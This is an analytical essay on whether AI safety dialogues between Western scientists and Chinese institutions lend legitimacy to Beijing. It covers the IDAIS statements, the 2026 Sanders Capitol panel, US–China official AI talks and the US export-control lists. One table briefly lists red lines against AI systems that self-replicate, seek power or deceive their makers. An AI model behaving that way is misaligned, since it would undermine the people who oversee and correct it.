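# Does AI safety engagement legitimize rival governments and surveillance-linked institutions?

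## Engagement with rival states on AI safety, and the charge against it

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, such as cyberattacks, the making of biological weapons, or the loss of human control over very capable systems. The United States and China do most of the advanced work in AI, and their governments see each other as strategic rivals. Since 2023, scientists and companies from both countries, with colleagues from Britain, Canada, Singapore and elsewhere, have still met to discuss these dangers, signed statements, made pledges and started some research together. Joint activity of this kind between people from rival states is usually called engagement.

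People who favor engagement argue that a dangerous system built in one country can do damage in every country, so each has an interest in how carefully the others work. Critics answer that China is an authoritarian state with a large surveillance apparatus and with universities that also do research for its military. They say that a respected Western scientist who shares a platform with a Chinese institution gives legitimacy to it and the government behind it, by leading some audience to believe that the institution is acceptable or has a right to the role it plays. In the spring of 2026, a quarrel over one such platform in the US Capitol drew in the Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee.

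### Track II dialogues and joint statements

Diplomats call official talks between governments track I. In a track II dialogue, experts who do not speak for their governments discuss matters that governments also deal with. Because participants cannot commit their governments to anything, they can try out an idea and drop it without making a concession. Afterwards they report what they learned to officials at home. An early example is the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons starting in 1957.

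In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) applied research on track II (unofficial) diplomacy to AI and judged such dialogues a promising way to reduce large-scale risks. They wrote as advocates, and Heide went on to run the organization behind the main series of dialogues.

A dialogue achieves little unless officials listen to the people who attended, so organizers look for participants who are free enough to talk and close enough to power to be heard. In China, looking for people that close to power quickly leads to people who hold state posts. Critics object to these participants' closeness to the government, which is also the reason to invite them.

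In this field, a joint statement is a nonbinding text on AI risk that scientists from several countries sign, usually at the end of a dialogue. They sign as individuals, but organizers generally list their titles and employers, so readers also see the names of institutions such as Tsinghua University or Anthropic.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The longest-running series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, or IDAIS. Four scientists convened the first meeting in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu who now teaches at Tsinghua. The research nonprofit FAR.AI organized the meeting with a Berkeley research center and the Ditchley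 Foundation (FAR.AI Staff, 2023, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*). Heide and Conor McGurk then founded the Safe AI Forum to run the series. The forum began inside FAR.AI and became independent in the second half of 2024 (*Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*). According to the series' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, it takes no money from corporate AI laboratories.

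| Meeting | What the signatories called for | Contact with officials and others |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford (Ditchley Park), October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance | Held just before the British government's AI Safety Summit |
| Beijing, March 2024 | "Red lines", including bans on systems that replicate themselves, seek power, deceive their makers or help build weapons of mass destruction | Meeting with senior Chinese officials and company heads |
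| Venice, September 2024 | Treatment of AI safety as a "global public good"; emergency agreements; research on verification | Policymakers joined, as did former Irish president Mary Robinson |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety evaluations and monitoring by developers; red lines that outsiders can verify | Meetings with senior Chinese officials and technology executives |
| London, April 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Governance experts helped with the drafting |

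The signatories include academics, company staff, and current and former government officials. Alongside academics such as Geoffrey Hinton, the Beijing list includes the chief executive of the Chinese AI developer Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who is listed without a title, both signed in Venice and Shanghai. The 32 Shanghai signatories in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* include two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. Ong Chen Hui, an official at the Singaporean government's media and communications authority, signed in Venice. "Experts who do not speak for their governments" therefore describes the role people take at the meetings, and some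 of them hold government jobs outside those meetings.

The Safe AI Forum and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hosted the fifth meeting at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Its statement, which Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) printed in full in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), is mainly about non-state actors, from terrorist groups to lone individuals. The signatories expected such actors, even those with minimal means, to gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They asked governments to harden hospitals, power grids and other critical infrastructure, and to build their own capacity to test advanced models. They also wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would make testing before release compulsory and allow wide release to be delayed, and to write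 this into a legal compact instead of relying on voluntary promises alone. They asked for stronger biological safeguards in models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordination.

Criminals and terrorists are an enemy that Washington and Beijing can share. The text contains no demands about governments' own cyber operations or state surveillance. The English and Chinese versions also define the shared enemy, non-state actors, differently. The English version defines them as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities, which would include a private contractor who hacks for a state. The Chinese footnote defines them as actors without government authorization, which would exclude that contractor. This may just be loose translation (the Chinese version also changes the "trillions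 of dollars" at stake to hundreds of billions), but people who sign a bilingual text put their names to both versions.

Whether governments act on the statements is hard to establish. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang claims that many governments, including China's, have used them as a reference in making policy, but he is one of the founders, so the claim needs independent support. Some comes from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, which traced how AI safety became a policy subject in China. It found that the presence of senior Chinese figures at the 2023 British summit, and among the signatories of a global statement on extinction risk, had "legitimized AI safety as a potential policy priority" there, though one that ranked below economic growth. That finding concerns forms of engagement other than IDAIS.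 It also describes AI safety gaining legitimacy inside China, which critics seldom mention and which is different from China gaining legitimacy abroad.

### The Chinese counterparts

Western participants deal again and again with a small set of Chinese organizations, and these stand at different distances from the state.

Tsinghua University, a public university in Beijing, is the most frequent partner. Two of the four founders of IDAIS work there. Xue Lan, a public policy scholar who signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements, also works there and directs the university's Institute for AI International Governance. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that do the work of a Western government's AI safety institute, lists this institute under international cooperation. The institute also has partners abroad. In July 2026, it ran an official event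 with the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance at a United Nations meeting in Geneva, attended by nearly 200 people, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *I-AIIG Co-hosts Official Side Event of the First UN Global Dialogue* (2026). Other parts of Tsinghua do defense research.

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) is closer to government. The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology oversees it, according to a laboratory page at Beijing Normal University. Beijing-AISI describes its work as research on monitoring, evaluating and guarding against AI risks. Its founding dean, Zeng Yi, is also a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national research academy, and signed the first three IDAIS statements.

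Concordia AI, a non-governmental group in Beijing whose founder, Brian Tse, signed in Shanghai, works largely as a go-between. It has held a workshop on safety testing with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. *International experts urge collective action to address emerging AIxBio risks*, from the American nonprofit NTI, announces a working group run jointly by NTI and Concordia AI on how to test models for dangerous biological capabilities. In October 2026, Concordia AI staff briefed OpenAI employees in San Francisco on China's approach to AI safety. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would slow its development of advanced AI if the United States did the same. The group's independence is limited, because any organization in Beijing can work only as long as the authorities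 let it.

### The Sanders panel

On 29 April 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, held a livestreamed panel at the Capitol on the existential threat from AI and the need for international cooperation. The speakers were Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, David Krueger of the Université de Montréal, and Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who joined by video from China. Three of the four had signed IDAIS statements, so the panel was partly a public meeting of people already involved in track II dialogue.

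Critics objected before anyone had spoken. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on X that Sanders was "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", and compared this to asking Hugo Chávez, the late Venezuelan president, for economic advice; Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback* quotes the post. Fox News collected other reactions. Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said he respected the senator's worries about AI but thought them overstated. He said Americans should discuss such issues without foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party as partners. Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina pointed to Tsinghua's ties to the party, and said that Beijing had just blocked Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus and Sanders now wanted to give the Chinese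 "a seat at the table". Stoll's article for the conservative Daily Wire, *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, made the same case more bluntly.

Some of this hostility was about domestic policy. A month earlier, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a halt to building new AI data centers until Congress passed wider rules. Democratic senator Mark Warner called the plan "idiocy" and said it would give China an edge. People who shared that view saw Chinese speakers at a Sanders event as a rival helping to slow American AI development.

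In his answer to reporters on the day, Sanders said that if President Trump could sit down with President Xi, leading scientists from the two countries could do so too, and that competition between the countries did not rule out cooperation on safety (Semafor, *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI*, 2026). His case gained some support on 14 May, when Bessent himself announced that American and Chinese delegations in Beijing were discussing AI guardrails and would set up a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Reuters, 2026). The London signatories had asked for much the same four weeks earlier. Bessent's two positions are compatible, however. He said Beijing was interested in talking because the United States was ahead, and one can hold that a government should bargain with a rival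 from strength but that a senator should not offer that rival's academics an audience of American voters.

Bessent's complaint fits badly with what the two men told that audience, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). It was Tegmark who attacked American regulation, saying that the United States regulates sandwiches more strictly than AI. Zeng talked about his institute's catalogue of 94 classes of safety threat. Xue called international governance fragmented. He also called the story of a US–China race an "inaccurate narrative", and it does suit Beijing to have that said in the Capitol.

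Six weeks later, on 10 June, Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas, the Intelligence Committee's chairman, asked the acting attorney general to investigate foreign influence on the American debate about data centers. Most of his letter (Cotton, 2026) concerns a network of nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai. It cites a Bitcoin Policy Institute report by a former adviser to Bessent. Domino Theory faulted that report for a lack of rigorous independent investigation. In one passage, Cotton wrote that two of the panel's four members were "Chinese government affiliates" and that one of these came from Tsinghua, which he called "a crown jewel of China's Military-Civil Fusion strategy", Beijing's policy of pooling civilian and military research. The Justice Department did not immediately comment, according to IANS's *US Senator seeks probe into China-linked AI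 campaign* (2026).

The label "affiliate" is accurate for both Zeng and Xue. Zeng works for the national academy and heads an institute under a city bureau. Profiles of him by two foreign hosts, Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* and Singapore Conference on AI's *Yi Zeng* (2025), also list a seat on the board of China's national committee for AI governance. Xue chairs that committee, which the Ministry of Science and Technology backs, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes him as a key adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. The IDAIS lists omit both men's roles on the committee, which reflects poorly on the organizers. But "affiliate" is a broad term. Fox News went further and called the two "officials", although their posts on record are academic and advisory. Cotton's letter offers no evidence that either man spoke on instructions, and its objections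 to Tsinghua concern defense laboratories, whereas Xue runs a policy institute there.

### Two charges in one

Bessent and Cotton worried most about foreign influence on American policy. An investigator would settle whether there was any by looking at money and instructions. That question is separate from the two charges that recur whenever Western scientists engage with China.

The first charge is that engagement raises a government's standing. Harrigan's "seat at the table" objection is an example. This charge holds only if some audience comes to think better of the government, and it hardly depends on who employs the person involved. A Chinese scientist with no objectionable ties could still make Beijing look like a responsible power by appearing in the Capitol. The second charge is that it is wrong to deal with certain institutions because of what they do, and Cotton cited Tsinghua's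 laboratories to make it. Publicity hardly matters in this case, because a private research project with a laboratory that builds tools for the police might be wrong even if it improved nobody's reputation.

Changing the venue, the publicity or the wording of a statement can answer the first charge, but answering the second requires changing the partner. Sobolik's phrase about partnering with adversaries could mean either charge, which is why much of the dispute over the panel missed the point.

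On the first charge, the critics' published remarks about the panel contain no evidence that it improved anyone's opinion of the Chinese government, and Sanders did not address the possibility. On the second, his comparison with Trump and Xi does little to help his case, because a president who wants an agreement with China has to deal with its leader, while a senator can choose among many Chinese scientists. His defenders would say he has fewer suitable options than that, because a scientist with no ties to the state has nobody in the Chinese government to report back to.

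## What legitimacy an engagement could confer

Anyone testing the charge that engagement raises Beijing's standing has to identify the audience and what that audience now thinks better of. Scholars of legitimacy have disagreed about whether, and how far, legitimacy depends on what an audience believes.

The organizational sociologist Mark Suchman wrote in 1995 that an organization has legitimacy when people generally see its actions as desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms of their society. They may see them that way because the organization is useful to them, because they approve of it morally, or because they have stopped questioning it. The third reason matters in a long series of meetings. By the fifth dialogue with Tsinghua, a Western university may no longer check whether Tsinghua is a suitable partner, even though nobody at the Western university has formed a good opinion of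 it.

The political theorist David Beetham thought belief was too weak a test of legitimacy, because a ruler could then make himself legitimate through propaganda. In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), he asked whether rulers gain and use power according to rules, whether beliefs shared by rulers and ruled can justify those rules, and whether the ruled show consent through their actions. A foreign scientist has almost no influence on any of this and cannot consent on behalf of Chinese citizens. By Beetham's standard, a government could gain much respect abroad without becoming more legitimate. Critics of engagement object to that respect, however, so Suchman's sense of legitimacy fits the dispute better.

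Christian von Soest and Julia Grauvogel (2017) distinguished six kinds of claim that authoritarian governments make to justify their rule: a founding story, an ideology, the leader's personal qualities, procedures such as elections, performance, and international engagement. A government that relies on international engagement tells its citizens that the world respects and needs their country. Von Soest and Grauvogel studied what governments claim, and citizens may not believe those claims.

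China's leaders do make this claim. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua's account of their 19 November meeting in Shenzhen, reports Xi as saying that the international community has welcomed the new footing of relations with Washington. The account covers AI safety in one sentence, after drugs, illegal migrants and telephone fraud.

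### Whose belief, and about what

An engagement can raise the standing of five things with at least four audiences. Evidence supports only a few of the combinations below, and the rest are possibilities.

| What gains standing | People at home, officials included | Foreign publics | Governments of third countries | Scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government | State media report that the world welcomes China's role | American voters hear calm Chinese experts on a Senate livestream | Australia agrees to hold an AI dialogue with China | Researchers feel easier about accepting official invitations |
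| Its AI program | Users trust Zhipu's models because its chief executive signed beside Geoffrey Hinton | Customers assume that Chinese models get the same testing as American ones | A ministry treats a safety pledge as a mark of quality when it buys a model | Engineers accept Chinese test results without repeating them |
| An institution | An institute with foreign partners beats domestic rivals for an official role | Readers see Tsinghua next to Anthropic on a list of signatories | Foreign safety institutes accept a Chinese body as their counterpart | Researchers write papers with a laboratory they used to avoid |
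| A person | Officials listen to an adviser whom foreigners invite | Viewers take Zeng Yi for an independent scientist | Zeng briefs the UN Security Council | Zeng joins the advisory panel of an international scientific report |
| The idea of AI safety | Catastrophic risk becomes a respectable subject in Beijing | Americans learn that some Chinese experts share their fears | China and 27 other countries sign the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 | Chinese laboratories do more research on alignment |

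When Harrigan objected to giving the Chinese "a seat at the table", he was thinking of the Chinese government and an American audience. But a single event can affect several of these beliefs in opposite directions. An appearance at the Capitol might raise Zeng's standing with officials in Beijing, who would see that Americans want to hear him, and lower it with American senators, who would learn that he heads an institute under a city bureau.

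Standing can also spread by association. A reader who respects Andrew Yao may come to think better of Tsinghua, and then of the government that runs it. Much of the critics' case relies on this last step, but it is also the easiest to reject, since many people admire Soviet mathematicians without admiring the Soviet Union.

Third-country governments may be the audience Beijing most wants. After the September summit with Washington, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. He also repeated that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. In November, after the Shenzhen summit, China and Australia agreed to set up their own dialogue on AI safety, governance and uses, as the Taiwanese newspaper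 site UDN reported in *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見*. The two prime ministers meet every year anyway, and nothing in the report suggests Australia was following the American example.

### What a signature tells an observer

We can use probability theory to work out how much an observer's opinion should change when respected scientists sign a statement with people from an AI program. Invented numbers are enough to show how.

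Suppose an observer gives a probability of 0.30 to the program being responsibly run. Suppose also that the scientists would sign with a responsible program with probability 0.8, and with an irresponsible one with probability 0.6. They sign. By Bayes' rule, the observer's new probability is the chance that the program is responsible and they sign, divided by the total chance that they sign:

(0.30 × 0.8) / (0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.6) = 0.24 / 0.66 = 0.36

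The signature hardly changes the observer's estimate, because these scientists sign with nearly anyone. If they would sign with an irresponsible program only one time in ten, the same calculation would put the probability that the program is responsible at 0.24 / 0.31, or 0.77.

| Signers (all numbers invented) | Would sign with a responsible program | Would sign with an irresponsible one | Belief if they sign | Belief if they refuse |
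|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easygoing | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Selective | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| Drawn to the most worrying cases | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.52 |

Selective signers therefore confer more legitimacy, which is uncomfortable for scientists who pride themselves on choosing partners carefully. The bottom row of the table describes people who talk to a program because they fear it, as arms negotiators do. Their presence should make the program look worse to an observer who knows their motive.

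An observer who knows how the scientists choose also cannot end up with too high an opinion on average. The selective group signs 31 percent of the time and refuses 69 percent of the time, and the observer's beliefs after each outcome, weighted by those chances, average to the starting 0.30. Engagement confers undeserved standing only if the observer makes a mistake, such as thinking the signers are selective when they are easygoing. Belief then rises to 0.77 when it should be only 0.36. Critics of engagement would have a stronger case if they argued that audiences make this mistake, and organizers could make it less likely by saying plainly how they choose participants.

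The IDAIS signatories probably belong in the first or third row. They sign statements about AI's dangers but do not inspect laboratories, and they would have had good reason to want Zhipu's chief executive at the Beijing meeting whether or not his company tested its models well. His presence on the list is therefore almost no evidence of how well Zhipu tests its models.

Real audiences may not reason like this. Scientists rarely announce that they have turned down an invitation, so the public sees who signed but not who refused, and can't estimate how selective anyone is. Many readers will treat fame as a sign of selectivity, but a Turing Award shows that someone is a great computer scientist, not that they have looked into a Chinese company. State media also choose which engagements to report, and whether their audience believes them is a separate question for studies of propaganda.

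Firm prior opinions matter too. Someone who starts at 0.02 rises only to 0.14 even when the selective group signs, so a senator who has made up his mind about Chinese AI can remain very doubtful after the best possible endorsement. He may well lower his opinion of the signers instead.

### What a president's visit does for a ruler

The evidence that recognition by outsiders has effects concerns presidents rather than scientists. In *State Visits and Leader Survival*, Malis and Smith (2021) asked whether meeting the American president helps foreign leaders stay in office. They matched visits from 1960 to 2013, whether the president hosted or traveled, with records of when and how leaders lost office. Their main analysis covers 1,156 leaders, 955 of whom lost office during the period, and compares years with a visit to years without one. It adjusts for economic growth, the leader's age, elections,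 protests, trade, American aid, and many other factors.

A visit went with a 51 to 70 percent lower risk of removal, depending on the kind of visit and the statistical model.

Presidents avoid meeting leaders who seem likely to lose power. The United States stopped exchanging visits with Anastasio Somoza of Nicaragua after 1973 but kept up its aid until he fell in 1979. Malis and Smith argue that this caution makes a visit informative to a ruler's opponents. A visit takes a president's time and may put his reputation at risk, and he has intelligence services to advise him, so opponents infer that a well-informed outsider expects the ruler to last. Some of them then decide against a coup or an uprising.

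The president's private information could produce the same pattern even if opponents ignored the visit, because he could choose to visit rulers who were likely to survive anyway. Malis and Smith answer that the association is stronger where a visit was less likely (after unrest, or for rulers whose human rights record Washington had criticized). They also find a stronger association for coups and other irregular removals, which are hard to foresee. Finally, they use the change in a president's priorities between first and second terms as a source of variation unrelated to the ruler's strength. This evidence makes an effect plausible, but it does not show how much of the 51 to 70 percent is due to the visit and how much to selection.

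Even taken at face value, the study's theory describes opponents learning that a ruler is strong, which differs from legitimacy because they need not think any better of him. A ruler can still benefit from being treated as unavoidable, which weakens the defense that engagement has not improved anyone's opinion of a government.

Very little of this applies to scientists. A professor who flies to Beijing for a workshop has no intelligence service informing her, and a would-be plotter learns nothing from her trip about Xi's hold on the party. But an endorsement still counts for more when it is informed and unexpected and requires a sacrifice, which agrees with the arithmetic above. A researcher who attends every conference in Shanghai confers less legitimacy than one who goes after refusing for ten years.

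Those who give recognition can also get something for it. After a visit, leaders voted more often with the United States at the United Nations and their countries imported more American goods. *Quid Pro Quo Diplomacy* (2024) models the bargaining behind such exchanges, in which leaders often make concessions to obtain public support from foreign leaders. Scientists who believe their presence is valuable to a Chinese host could ask for something in return, such as the publication of safety test results.

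### Unofficial talks once presidents meet

Defenders of unofficial dialogue can argue that if the American president receives Xi at the White House, a few scientists' signatures give Beijing no standing it does not already have. The official contacts of 2026 make it possible to test this argument.

American and Chinese officials had held one formal dialogue on AI before, in May 2024. It produced no joint statement or project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. That November, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes a two-year freeze on direct engagement between the governments on AI safety after the May talks.

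Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 seemed likely to end it. China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that the presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue. The White House had not yet formally announced the dialogue, and Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to agree on them with a competitor. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led a first exchange in the United States in September. The teams met during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

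Xi then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed on a continuing dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese version. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the White House said the leaders had settled on "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", while Beijing kept using "AI".

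The presidents met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement. Xinhua's account of the meeting includes only a general remark from Xi that AI must always remain under human control. Officials had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November.

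The argument from the margin is good when applied to the Chinese government's standing. *Does Public Diplomacy Sway Foreign Public Opinion?* (Goldsmith, Horiuchi and Matush, 2021) found that a visit by a national leader raises the host public's approval of that leader's performance, as summarized in Dartmouth's *Study* (2021). Xi's state visit is far more likely to have improved Americans' opinion of him in 2026 than two academics speaking to the Capitol by video link.

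However, the argument depends on when the engagement took place. The Venice, Shanghai and London meetings of IDAIS took place between the official talks of May 2024 and those of September 2026. During that time, Western scientists were offering regular contact on AI safety that Washington was not. The Sanders panel took place two weeks before Trump's trip to Beijing. Anyone who relies on this argument now would have to give it up if the official dialogue froze again.

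Summits between governments confer no legitimacy on particular institutions or people, so a scientific engagement can still give them some. Nobody learns from a meeting between Trump and Xi whether a laboratory in Beijing tests its models properly, or whether a Tsinghua institute does independent work. But when a well-known computer scientist collaborates with that laboratory, other scientists take it as an endorsement, which no number of summits could provide.

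Even if unofficial talks add no legitimacy once presidents meet, they can still contribute in other ways, because the official talks are thin. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the text on the incident channel defines an incident, and who sits at each end of the channel. People outside government had been working on such details. In May, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy proposed a way to communicate about AI incidents, talks about terminology, and technical exchanges on testing, according to AI Safety China.

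By the autumn, Chinese commentary was covering similar subjects. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected the November round to take up what counts as a major risk, which incidents each side must report, and how quickly. It said it had talked to people close to the Chinese negotiators and to central participants in US–China track II dialogues, which suggests that people in Beijing still think the track II participants worth asking. The overlap in subjects does not prove that the unofficial talks shaped the official agenda, since hotlines are an old idea from nuclear diplomacy.

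The incident channel may bring governments closer to the institutions that critics worry about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work through existing safety institutes. China's self-described counterpart to the British and American institutes is a network centered on Tsinghua.

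### How AI safety gained standing in China

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the best documented case of engagement conferring legitimacy. The engagement most clearly legitimized a set of ideas and the people who held them. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) reconstructed the association's origin for Carnegie in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. Guest had argued for international AI safety dialogues two years earlier, so he was not neutral on whether they work.

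A small group of Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s, while officials cared mainly about keeping politically sensitive material out of AI output. In May 2023, senior Chinese figures signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Others signed the first IDAIS statement that October. In November, the British government invited China to its summit at Bletchley Park despite strong objections at home, and China joined the summit's declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States also announced their safety institutes there.

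This gave the worried scientists something to copy. At a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in June 2024, Max Tegmark's comments prompted several Chinese panelists to say they would like a Chinese safety institute. A month later, the Communist Party's leadership included a system for supervising AI safety among its goals for the next five years, without saying which risks it meant. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, and some already claimed the title on their websites. In September, Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations that named a Chinese AI safety network.

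CnAISDA finally appeared in February 2025, at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. It is a coalition of existing bodies, so the government did not have to choose one of them. The members include Tsinghua, where the association has its address and telephone number, and an industrial research center under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology that also does work for the military sector. The launch therefore gave AI safety an official home in China and brought an institution that does defense work into international safety discussions.

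How much foreign recognition contributed to this is uncertain, whatever weight Singer and colleagues give it, because domestic advocates were already pushing. In 2021, the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms, from an advisory body that Xue Lan chaired, that called for AI to remain under human control. Xi used almost the same words in Shenzhen in 2026, but his remark need not have resulted from foreign engagement, since the norms came two years before both Bletchley and IDAIS.

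The new standing had not led to much restraint by mid-2025 either. CnAISDA mainly represented China abroad and advised the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test advanced models itself, although some of its members did. It also had not brought about rigorous safety requirements for Chinese developers. Singer and colleagues think Beijing backed it mostly because it wanted a part in global discussions. If they are right, the prospect of a place in those discussions, which critics of engagement want to deny Beijing, helped China's safety advocates win their own government's support.

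## Checking an institution's surveillance and military ties

The charge that it is wrong to deal with certain institutions depends on what those institutions do, and the dispute over the Sanders panel produced few facts about that. In the passage IANS quotes, Senator Cotton called Tsinghua "a host to multiple defence research laboratories" but did not name any. Someone deciding on an invitation needs to know which laboratories these are, what they work on, and whether the people they would meet have any connection to those laboratories.

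A sensible check begins by identifying the exact organization involved. The checker then searches the government lists for it, reads the reason given for any listing, and looks for contracts, patents, papers and joint laboratories. Finally, the checker grades each tie by how close and recent it is and how much it bears on the planned work. Searching the lists is quick, but reasonable people will disagree about the grading.

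### Which organization it is

Chinese research bodies often have similar English names. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is on a US government trade blacklist, is a different body from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng Yi heads. The academy's blacklist entry gives four other names, one of them just "Zhiyuan". It is safest to ask a prospective partner for its registered Chinese name and 18-character registration code, and search for those.

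Coalitions are harder to check than single institutions. A foreign institute that makes an agreement with the China AI Safety and Development Association should find out which members will sign it, receive the data and pay the bills, because at least one member also works for the military sector. A professor with three posts raises the same problem, since an invitation may come through any of the three.

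### The three American lists

Washington keeps several lists of foreign organizations, and people often confuse them. Three matter most here.

The Commerce Department's Entity List names organizations to which exports of controlled US goods and technology need a license. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on it. The Federal Register notice *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) states that the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on "specific and articulable facts", that an organization has acted against US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The committee can add an organization by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote, so a single department can keep an organization on the list.

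The Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDN List) carries the harshest restrictions. Americans may not deal with anyone on it at all, and banks must freeze any assets they hold for them.

The Defense Department's 1260H list, named after a section of a 2021 defense law, is broader and weaker. It covers "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. Mondaq's *Department Of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026) explains that a company qualifies under the law if certain military, security or other government bodies own it, control it or are merely affiliated with it. A company also qualifies if it contributes to military-civil fusion, the policy that Cotton cited against Tsinghua. The latest edition, from June 2026, has 188 names.

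| | Entity List | SDN List | 1260H list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A committee of several departments, chaired by Commerce | The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control | The Defense Department (in 2026, its deputy secretary) |
| Test | Reasonable cause to believe that the organization acts against US security or foreign policy, or may do so | The organization meets the criteria in a sanctions law or a president's order | Ownership, control or affiliation, or a contribution to military-civil fusion |
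| What follows | Exporters need a license, which Commerce usually refuses | A ban on dealings and a freeze on assets | No general ban; loss of US defense business and some other restrictions |
| Way off | A request to the committee, which must agree unanimously | A petition to the Treasury | A request for reconsideration with evidence, or a lawsuit |

None of the three follows the procedures of a criminal trial. Commerce adds names without advance notice or public comment, and it publishes its reasons but seldom its evidence. Requesting removal is fairly easy (Commerce estimates 15 hours of paperwork), but the organization has to rebut evidence it may not have seen.

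A Western scientist can sit on a panel with someone from an institute on the Entity List, and published research mostly falls outside the export rules. But for some listed organizations, sending anything subject to US export rules requires a license, including ordinary equipment and unpublished software as well as advanced chips. A safety team that sent such a partner its unpublished test code could need a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce Department agency that runs the list, says exporters can always apply for one, but the usual policy is a presumption of denial.

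A 1260H listing restricts less, because Americans can generally still deal with the company, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Department Of War Expands Section 1260H List* (2026). But it could affect AI safety researchers unexpectedly, because a new law treats every company on the list as a biotechnology company of concern, and recipients of federal money may not buy biotechnology equipment or services from such companies. An American laboratory that tests AI models for biological risks on a federal grant would have to check where its gene sequencers came from.

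### Subsidiaries and the suspended affiliates rule

A company may be missing from the list even though its parent is on it. Commerce listed Inspur Group, a large Chinese cloud computing company, in March 2023 but did not add six of its subsidiaries until March 2025.

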